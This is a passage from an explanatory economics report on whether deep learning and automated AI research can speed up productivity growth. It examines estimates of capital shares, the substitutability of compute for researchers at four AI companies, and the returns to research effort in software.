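The value of θ is no better established. The studies in the paper's own review put it anywhere from 0.02 to 1.44.

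| θ | Growth at a 6% capital share | Growth at a 34% capital share | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.7-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.9-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.3-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 2.8-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.6% | 6.5% | 4.2-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.4% | no steady state | – |

Growth increases in every row, as Proposition 1 requires, but how much it increases depends heavily on a parameter that the vision study didn't estimate.

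### The ratio or the levels

With the raw elasticities, the pooled estimates give growth of 1.2% to 1.5%, which is more than 0.9% but less than double. So it matters a good deal whether using only the ratio is justified.

Nobody knows how the odds of labelling a picture correctly convert into economic productivity. If useful progress rises with the square of measured progress, the true β and γ are both twice the estimates, and if it rises with the square root, they are both half the estimates. Their ratio is the same in every case, because changing how output is measured doesn't change how much extra compute makes up for a missing scientist.

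θ has a similar problem. Someone who defined technology as the square root of the odds would get the same β and γ from the regressions, but 1 − θ would be twice as large. The 0.5 comes from studies in which technology means something else, such as a stock of patents. Putting it in the same formula as the raw vision elasticities combines numbers from different scales.

A ratio alone can't determine growth, though, because growth also depends on the levels of β and γ. The published projection keeps γ at 0.4 while deep learning adds 0.18 to β, so their sum rises from 0.43 to 0.61. Doubling both people and equipment then raises the rate of discovery by 52% after the switch to deep learning, compared with 34% in ordinary research.

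The vision data don't show any such improvement. Taken at face value, they imply that doubling both inputs has an effect of 34% to 39%, though the problem of scale makes this a weak comparison.

In the borderline case of Proposition 1, β + γ instead stays at 0.43 and only the split changes. A capital share of 34% then implies a β of 0.145 and a γ of 0.281, almost exactly the raw pooled estimates. Growth is then 1.2%. So about 0.3 points of the rise from 0.9% to 2.1% come from research becoming more capital-intensive. The other 0.9 points come from assuming that capital becomes more important without scientists becoming less important.

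That assumption could be true. A new instrument can make a laboratory more productive without making its staff less important, and 0.4 is well within the range of earlier estimates of γ. But the near doubling depends on this assumption about how deep learning affects research in general.

### How long the steady state takes to arrive

The projection has no date. Besiroglu and colleagues note that slow adoption of deep learning would prolong the transition, but in their model the transition is extremely slow even with instant adoption.

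Away from the steady state, the growth rate of technology changes by this proportion each year:

β × (growth of capital) + γn − (1 − θ)g

If all US research switched to a 34% capital share tomorrow, with technology at first growing at the old 0.9% and capital keeping pace with output, the growth rate would rise from 0.897% to 0.900% in the first year. It would reach 1.05% after 50 years and 1.2% after a century. Getting halfway from 0.9% to 2.1% would take about 200 years.

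For comparison, the economist Wendner cites a classic estimate that economies close about 2% of the distance to their steady state each year, and so half of it in 35 years. Later studies questioned whether convergence is that slow. This model converges even more slowly because capital growth depends on new ideas raising output, and new ideas depend on capital growth.

A real switch might well start with a jump. Laboratories would buy a lot of equipment at once, whereas the model fixes the fraction of capital that goes to research. Deep learning might also make researchers more productive immediately, which would raise δ. Either could bring decades of faster growth. How much faster would depend on the size of the jump, which can't be inferred from the 2.1% to 2.4% figures.

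US statistics don't yet show a clear acceleration. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports TFP growth of 0.8% in 2025. Growth averaged 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% between 2007 and 2019. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, which Besiroglu and colleagues used for their historical averages, rose by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026, but fell by 0.4% when adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines.

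In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), the San Francisco Fed estimates the probability that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025 at 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. The bank's economists see a resemblance to the mid-1990s, when output per hour also picked up before TFP did and the computer boom became obvious only in hindsight. Investment in AI can raise output per hour by giving workers more equipment, so TFP is the better indicator of faster growth in ideas. But a transition that takes centuries would not be visible in three years of data, so these figures are hardly evidence for or against the projection.

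### Slower population growth

Productivity growth in the formula is proportional to n, and an n of 1% a year now looks too high for the United States. In *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office projects that the population will grow 0.3% a year over the next decade and 0.1% a year from 2037 to 2056, then shrink. The pooled estimates give productivity growth of 0.6% to 0.7% a year if n is 0.3%, and 0.2% if n is 0.1%.

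The proportional gain remains because n affects ordinary research in the same way. A country with deep learning in every laboratory would still grow 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as the same country without it, but it might grow more slowly than the United States does today.

One reply is that research depends on the number of researchers, which can grow faster than the population for a long time. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) find in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* that the US research workforce grew by 2.1% a year between 1968 and 2019. Ideas also cross borders, and Jones expects many more talented researchers to come from China and India, and from women whom barriers once kept out of research. These sources could last for decades, but all are limited, because the share of people who do research can't rise above 100%. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones considers it a distinct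 possibility that the world's population will eventually decline.

Full automation of research would also end the dependence on births, but the projection excludes this possibility because all the research labour in it is human.

### Partial adoption

The projection also assumes that every field of research becomes as capital-intensive as computer vision. Because the formula curves upwards, partial adoption brings less than a proportional share of the benefit. Suppose that half of all research spending moves to a 34% capital share and the other half stays at 6%. The overall share is then 20%, and growth is 1.25%. Half the adoption has delivered less than a third of the gain. (This treats research as a single sector with an average capital share, which is crude, but so is the original model.)

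Besiroglu and colleagues say they don't know how fast deep learning is spreading through research, and that some fields may be unable to use current methods. They are also unsure whether the ideas deep learning produces are as useful to later researchers as other ideas. A neural network that predicts well without explaining why may leave little for others to build on. But anyone can download a trained model and adapt it to a new problem, which is rarely possible with a scientist's expertise. In the formula, such differences in usefulness would change θ, and the table of θ values shows how much even a small change could affect the result.

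### If scientists are hard to replace

In the steady state, capital grows faster than the research workforce forever. This can keep raising growth only because the model sets σ between capital and researchers to 1. With a lower σ, capital's share of research spending shrinks as capital accumulates.

The vision data suggested a σ close to 1, but Growiec and colleagues estimate 0.7 to 0.8 for US research as a whole, using patent applications to measure ideas. At a σ of 0.75, with capital per researcher growing by about 2.1% a year, a capital share of 34% would fall to about 27% in 50 years. The share would eventually approach zero, and the feedback loop would disappear. If the combined elasticity, β + γ, stayed at its initial 0.61, growth would gradually fall to 1.2%.

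Their estimate also has weaknesses. Capital per researcher only about doubled over the 51 years they studied, which is a narrow range for measuring σ. They also built their capital series from research investment in the national accounts, which includes researchers' salaries as well as equipment. Their "capital" is therefore partly the accumulated work of past researchers, and may be harder to substitute for people than computers are. Finally, deep learning took off only in the 2010s, so most of the period provides little evidence about it.

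The value of σ matters even more for computing than for other equipment, because computing keeps getting cheaper. The model has one kind of capital with a constant price. If research equipment instead became 5% cheaper every year relative to other goods, the steady-state growth rate at a σ of 1 would be 3.5 percentage points higher, an increase larger than the published projection. With σ below 1, the same fall in prices would speed up research at first but make scientists the bottleneck sooner.

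## Experimental compute and staff at four AI companies

Estimates of σ for US research as a whole are a poor guide to AI companies, where the scarce equipment is experimental compute. If AI workers become plentiful and chips don't, progress will depend on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure this inside the industry, using four companies: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and DeepSeek (a Chinese developer). They got two results, one implying that AI labour could replace experiments fairly easily and the other that it could hardly replace them at all.

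### When more AI workers keep progress accelerating

Their model combines research labour, L, which counts both people and AI workers, with experimental compute, K_exp:

dA/dt = δ × A^θ × F(K_exp, L)^λ

F is the usual formula with an elasticity of substitution σ, but with weights of s on compute and 1 − s on labour instead of a half each.

Suppose A doubles, so the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if dA/dt more than doubles, because an exact doubling would leave the percentage growth rate unchanged. Part of the increase comes from θ. The rest has to come from the additional labour, and σ determines how much that labour contributes when experimental compute stays fixed.

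| σ between experimental compute and research labour | Condition for explosive progress | The same condition if θ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | θ > 1 | impossible |
| Exactly 1 | θ + (1 − s)λ > 1 | r > 1 / (1 − s) |
| Above 1 | θ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |

If σ is above 1, doubling labour eventually comes close to doubling research effort. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits how high research effort can go. Progress can then accelerate forever only if θ exceeds 1, but in that case a human team of constant size could have sustained the acceleration without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

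The middle case depends on compute's share of research spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is about two thirds at AI companies. At that share, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26%, and r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. None of their central estimates of r is that high. The guess looks reasonable for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the company had total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Even if all the rest had gone to research staff, compute would have made up 59% of research spending.

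### Inferring σ from what companies buy

A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, it will buy more compute per researcher, and the size of the response reveals σ:

ln(K_exp / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

Here H is the number of human researchers, w is their pay and p is the price of a unit of compute. If the price of compute halves and pay stays the same, a company with a σ of 0.5 buys 41% more compute per researcher, so compute's share of its budget falls. With a σ of 2, it buys four times as much per researcher, and the share rises.

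(The equation leaves out AI workers. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research labour before 2025, and consider 2024 a borderline case.)

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 company-years, although these date ranges add up to only 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data provider that doesn't separate researchers from operations and product staff. This doesn't matter if researchers were always the same fraction of the total, but OpenAI's mix of staff presumably changed when ChatGPT turned it into a consumer business.

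The best pay data come from financial statements, which give total staff costs for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the other years, Whitfill and Wu estimated salaries from job advertisements, news reports and websites such as Glassdoor, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. Compute prices are cloud rental rates, adjusted for chip speed. This adjustment required some guesswork about which chips each company used each year. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and the faster H100 in 2024.

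Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute in a given year by adding up the public estimates for its notable models. If the company released nothing major that year, they used the previous year's figure. They found almost no public data on experimental compute. The news site *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

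### Two values of σ from the same purchases

The baseline regression gives a σ of 2.58. When Whitfill and Wu simulate errors in their data, the rough 95% interval widens to between 1.3 and 3.9, which is still above 1. Taken literally, the baseline estimate means that if the relative price of compute halves, a company will buy about six times as much of it per employee.

But the baseline treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. If ideas need testing at close to full scale, bigger models make every test more expensive. The alternative version therefore replaces experimental compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

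E = x × K_exp / K_train

K_train is training compute, and x represents how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Putting E into the formula adds a term to the regression:

ln(K_exp / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + (1 − σ) × ln K_train + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a rough interval of −0.9 to 0.7. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers add nothing unless they also get more frontier-scale experiments.

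An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose pay stays the same while the price of compute falls to a quarter of what it was. A company's staff grows fivefold, and its training runs and experimental compute both grow 100-fold. Compute per employee rises 20-fold in response to a fourfold fall in price, so σ is about 2.2. The result changes if we count experiments instead of compute. Each frontier-scale test needs 100 times the compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs 25 times as much. The company runs as many tests as before but has five times as many employees, so experiments per employee fall fivefold in response to a 25-fold rise in price, and σ is 0.5.

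Spending on compute rises fivefold relative to spending on pay in both calculations. If the relevant input is compute, its price fell and the company bought enough extra to raise its total spending on it, as buyers do with a good substitute. If the relevant input is experiments, their price rose and the company still spent more on them, as buyers do with something they can't replace.

The gap between the two versions survives several checks:

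| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 company-years) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23 company-years) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 years) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages in place of researchers' pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row deals with the possibility that better research methods raised both researchers' pay and the amount of compute each of them could use, which would look like substitution without being any. General wages for skilled workers in the area should affect what AI companies pay but not how AI research works. (The check is simplified here: the regression uses local wages to predict relative prices, and then uses the prediction.)

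Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, which overstates the support for the baseline. The baseline σ is above 1, but one of the other estimates is 0.89, and the conditions for explosive progress are different when σ is below 1. Neither 0.89 nor the estimate of 1.49 from recent years differs significantly from 1.

### The fixed ratio of one third

Since experimental compute is always a third of training compute in these data, the left-hand side of both regressions is really training compute per employee. The number of frontier experiments, E, is constant for every company in every year, apart from x. And in the second regression, training compute appears on both sides. Subtracting it from both leaves:

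−ln H = σ × ln(w / p) − σ × ln K_train + constant

This regression gives exactly the same estimate of σ from prices, and it contains no data on experiments. The −0.10 therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when compute was cheap relative to pay.

Errors in the training compute figures lower the estimate of σ further. If the figure for some year is 50% too high, both sides of the original regression are too high by the same amount. The formula predicts a one-for-one relationship between the two sides when σ is zero. Such errors therefore raise the coefficient on training compute towards 1. Because training compute and relative pay rose together, this lowers the coefficient on relative pay, which Whitfill and Wu use as their estimate of σ.

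The paper acknowledges in a footnote that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time, and that the one based on experiments could be "badly wrong" because it in effect assumes a constant number of experiments. It still argues for taking the experiment-based estimate seriously, on the grounds that adding training compute as a control should not have changed σ if the baseline were correct. This would be a fair test with real experimental data. But training compute is already on the left-hand side, so any noise in the data will make the control change σ even if the baseline is right.

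The baseline estimate of 2.58 is probably too high because it attributes the growth in compute per employee to falling prices, when companies also bought more compute because they had found that bigger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them. The other estimate is biased towards zero, so the true value could easily be above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and others that calls the findings inconclusive.

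### What companies spend on experiments

OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute spending is uncertain even for 2024. Documents the company shared with investors listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, a ratio of one third, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Josh You of Epoch AI assumed two years, which raises the research cost for 2024 to $2 billion and the ratio to two thirds. Outsiders also don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so he added the two together and separately estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5.

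The final training runs accounted for roughly $500 million of the $5 billion. Most of the rest went to experiments, models that OpenAI never released and generating artificial training data. If all of the remaining $4.5 billion counts as experimental compute, OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training, which is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. The gap in computation is smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments and a dollar therefore buys fewer operations (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

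An error of this kind would be harmless if it were the same every year. Multiplying all the experimental compute by 27 changes only the constant in the regression. The damage comes from a ratio that drifts. In the invented example, experimental compute grew 100-fold, as fast as training runs. Changing only that number gives:

| Growth in experimental compute | σ, counting compute | σ, counting experiments |
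|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100-fold, keeping pace with training runs | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 500-fold | 3.3 | 0.0 |

If experimental compute grew only 20-fold, then spending on compute kept pace with spending on staff, and both versions give a σ of 1. A fivefold change in the ratio over the whole period is enough to remove the contradiction or make it considerably worse.

Nobody has published such a series for any of the four companies. Denain and Wu could compare only single periods at three companies, two of them Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked elsewhere, but Z.ai's doesn't.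 MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, without which it drops to about 12%.

Differences between companies that stay the same over time would not bias σ, because each company has its own constant in the regressions. But the ratio at DeepMind probably changed between 2014, when its researchers were teaching small networks to play Atari games, and 2024.

### The bottleneck argument and its replies

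The argument that compute will limit AI research requires only a σ below 1, but the ceiling on progress varies enormously with σ. Forethought calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress around 30 times faster. That meets the model's definition of a bottleneck, though few people living through it would call it one. With a σ of zero, if labour and experiments started in balance, the extra labour would not speed up progress at all.

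Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers thought this 900-fold increase in labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

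These guesses imply rough values of σ. With equal weights on labour and compute and no crowding, a doubling implies a σ of about 0.5, and the most optimistic guess, a 20-fold speed-up, implies about 0.93, slightly below 1. But crowding could produce the same speed-ups even if σ is 1. For example, with a λ of 0.5, 900 times the labour gives an initial speed-up of 5.5. The interviews took place in March 2024 with people from the interviewers' professional networks, so they are more useful for identifying mechanisms than for numerical estimates.

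More labour could reduce wasted compute by catching subtle bugs before a run starts, stopping unpromising runs early and designing each experiment to yield more information. Some of the researchers thought better design could bring very large gains. Another thought that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get.

A second possibility is to run many small experiments in place of a few large ones. Small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, which AI labour would cut. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

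This argument is about the quantity Whitfill and Wu call x, which they treat as fixed, so it has no effect on their conditions. If AI researchers are better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, x rises as the algorithms improve, and the number of useful experiments can grow without new chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed for this reason. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, but these runs may reveal less about what works as frontier models grow.

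Better algorithms might also make the experiments themselves cheaper. If doubling A halves the compute that each test needs, experiments and AI labour both double on the same chips. The condition for explosive progress is then θ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ, because neither input falls behind the other. (The effective price of compute would also have fallen faster than rental rates did, which would bring the baseline estimate of σ closer to 1, though not below it.)

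Chan and colleagues note that this solution doesn't work in the frontier version. More efficient algorithms increase effective experimental compute and effective training compute equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. That holds as long as the company keeps using all its training compute for the largest model it can make. It could instead keep its models at today's level of ability for a while, so that experiments need less compute. Progress would then mean running equally capable AI on fewer chips, which would still give the company more AI researchers, though not smarter ones.

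Applying either estimate of σ to automated research also calls for caution because the companies' compute grew much faster than their staff between 2014 and 2024. Automation would instead add a large amount of labour to a fixed stock of experimental compute, and the data don't directly show what would happen in that case.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Published company accounts would remove some of the uncertainty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute as a percentage of all AI research and development spending, and rates this as highly feasible because they already track these costs for budgets and taxes. Several years of such reports would show whether compute's share rose. They could not determine σ alone, because they would not show whether to count compute or frontier-scale experiments.

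A randomised trial would avoid the problem of companies choosing their own inputs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much they innovate. It also suggests testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Only a few companies could run the largest of these tests, because checking an idea at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

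Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising staff as well as compute. Because that is expensive, they also suggest two cheaper versions. One is to vary the amount of AI labour teams get, instead of human labour. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The managers' three answers could be used to work out λ, the weight on compute and σ, but they would have to be implausibly precise. Suppose that doubling both inputs would double progress, and that the two have equal weights. Doubling only the researchers then multiplies progress by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.46 if it is 2. Few managers could tell these results apart. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would separate them more, but no manager has experience of that.

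This is a good argument for the trial with AI labour. A company can give a randomly chosen team a hundred times as many AI agents, which it couldn't do with human colleagues. The result would reflect the agents available at the time, including any weaknesses in choosing experiments, so it might understate how much compute more capable agents could save.

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments and surveys inside AI companies as future work. No company appears to have published an experiment since then that randomly allocated staff and compute.

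*TasteVal* (2026) comes closest so far to measuring σ, by testing judgement under a fixed compute budget. An AI system gets 40 hours on one H100 chip, spread over at most 120 hours, to achieve the best score it can on a research task. It decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Comparing AI systems with human experts on this test can show whether better choices get more out of the same compute, which is one way labour might replace experiments. Measuring σ would also require varying the budget, for example by repeating the task with 4 hours and with 400 hours of compute.

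## Whether AI's help with AI research can sustain itself

The elasticity σ determines how far extra AI labour can raise research effort. The progress from that effort depends on r, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and a shortage of chips doesn't limit it, progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

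Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary company that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the company's software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the pattern leads to infinitely many doublings within eight months. When each doubling takes k times as many papers as the one before:

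r = ln 2 / ln k

When k is 3, r is 0.63, and when k is 1.5, r is 1.7. When k is 2, r is exactly 1 and every doubling takes two months.

Progress cannot actually become infinite in eight months. A fixed number of chips can presumably do only so much, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. New models also take time to train, three months or more at the frontier according to Chan and colleagues. Forethought replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

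Progress that is slowing down can still be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the company gets five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, in about ten months.

### Estimates of r for software

The most detailed estimate comes from chess. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength, and used the number of tests its developers ran each day as a measure of research effort. They converted strength into efficiency by calculating how much faster a computer would have to be for the older program to play equally well. About 99 rating points count as a doubling of efficiency. The best fit gives λ = 0.39 and θ = 0.52, so r = 0.83.

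The naive method gives a very different answer of 2.4, which is the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency divided by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests. This method treats Stockfish's pace as permanent, but in the fitted equation, effort that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish did better than that partly because its developers added a small neural network in 2020, which caused a sudden jump, and probably also because it was still making early gains.

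For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average doubling time to measure progress, and they measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. This is too little data to determine λ and θ, so they started with a very wide range of possible values, which put r anywhere from about 0.03 to 38, and used the data to narrow it.

| Software | r (90% interval) | Naive estimate |
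|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |

(The interval for Stockfish is a rough one, worked out from the standard error.)

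For vision and reinforcement learning, the careful estimate is almost the same as the naive one, but this isn't reassuring. An average doubling time doesn't show whether progress was slowing down, so no statistical method could have found the problem that the chess data revealed. If the naive figure for computer vision were as far off as the one for chess, the true r would be about 0.5.

The high figure for SAT solvers has a particularly weak basis. Its doubling time of two years comes from a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual doubling time for Moore's Law.

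In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used the same method but counted papers, and also covered language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Their central estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is wide and includes values below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed AI progress down, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

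That result depends a lot on where r falls in the range. In Forethought's imaginary company, where the first doubling takes six months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 19 months if r is 1.9, and after about four years if r is 1.2.

Forethought's best guess for r is higher, roughly 1 to 4. It starts from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and adds one for algorithms in general, which improved by about 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. The naive method puts r at about 4 for these figures. Forethought then raises its guess for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, by up to a factor of two for each. Both adjustments go in a sensible direction, but their size is a matter of judgement. The guess is also not independent evidence, since it relies on the same few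 data sets.

### Two growth rates that nobody measures well

Because there is so little data on language models, most estimates of r are essentially the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort has several inputs, so its growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending on each.

Ho and Whitfill did this calculation for OpenAI, using data from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. In logarithms, with two thirds of the weight on compute:

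r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This is below all three of their estimates based on papers, and just under the threshold. (If σ is 1, the threshold is about 3.)

Both ways of counting effort leave out relevant work. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, whose work doesn't appear in its budget. University research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. Counting only papers on language models leaves out work from other fields. The transformer depends on "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network, which came largely from computer vision. Adding all vision papers would fix that omission but include a lot of irrelevant work.

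The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is no easier to estimate, because researchers usually infer it from the improvement in AI that growth in compute doesn't explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.7-fold a year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. People usually round the 2.7 to three.

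The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues list two later estimates for the entire process of making a model. One is 3.5-fold a year, and the other, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10-fold. With OpenAI's growth in effort, a 10-fold rate would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0.

Both calculations assume progress is steady. Ho and Whitfill suspect it may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, an average over the past decade is too high for the earlier years and too low for the present.

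### Why gains that depend on scale matter

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the size of an algorithmic gain also depends on how much compute a model uses. The usual estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years. For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over the same period.

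Most of the gain at large scale came from two changes. The first language models to do well were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Replacing them with transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from. Between these changes, there were long periods of small refinements.

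The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it reached about 350-fold by 2023. If a company had adopted the transformer early and never had another idea, it would still have pulled further ahead of a rival using LSTMs as its own training runs grew. This growing lead would have appeared in the statistics as algorithmic progress, even though the company had only bought more chips.

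This is a serious problem for forecasts of what AI could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. They take the rate of algorithmic progress from a period of rapidly growing compute and assume that it would continue without the growth. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability depends on algorithms, A, and training compute, T, as follows:

ability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A is 50, doubling A doubles ability, but doubling it again has no effect until the company gets more compute. Automated researchers could then keep producing excellent algorithms that no existing data centre is large enough to use.

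Finding such algorithms may take a lot of compute too. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reasonable reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept building larger data centres and had little reason to look for anything else. University groups, which have few chips, already work on making small runs more effective. A company with a fixed supply of chips and a million AI researchers might do the same. The historical data can't show how well this would work, because no leading company has been in that position. Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 if hardware stays fixed, which puts the threshold well inside the range.

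### A condition with three factors

The test of whether r exceeds 1 assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort, since the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. That would be roughly right if AI did everything. At present, people and AI share the work, and new models help mostly by being more capable, not more numerous. (Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.)

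Cunningham and colleagues therefore trace the loop through the ability of the models. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress can keep accelerating with no growth in people or physical compute if:

r × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to algorithms) > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

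They use 1 for r because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They use 6.5 for the response of ability to algorithms. This figure comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, and it means doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

The response of research effort to ability is the number they lack, so they solve for the value that would make the product exactly 1:

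1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

For each one-point gain to lead to another, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. The extra effort then raises algorithmic efficiency by 15%, which adds 0.154 × 6.5, or one point, to the ability of later models.

Actual models seem to fall short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is:

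4^(1/16) = 1.09

So each point came with about 9% more output. Reaching the threshold would have required about a 12-fold uplift over those 16 points.

A loop that can't sustain itself can still matter. At 9% per point, one extra point of ability from any outside source, such as a larger data centre, eventually leads to another 0.56 points through better research. Those lead to a further 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. If the figures were right and stayed constant, AI's help would more than double the long-run gain from everything else companies do.

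### How much of the calibration is guesswork

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. Several of its inputs are assumptions, and some others measure something slightly different from what the formula requires.

| Input | Value | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | Covers pretraining only, with data up to 2023 |
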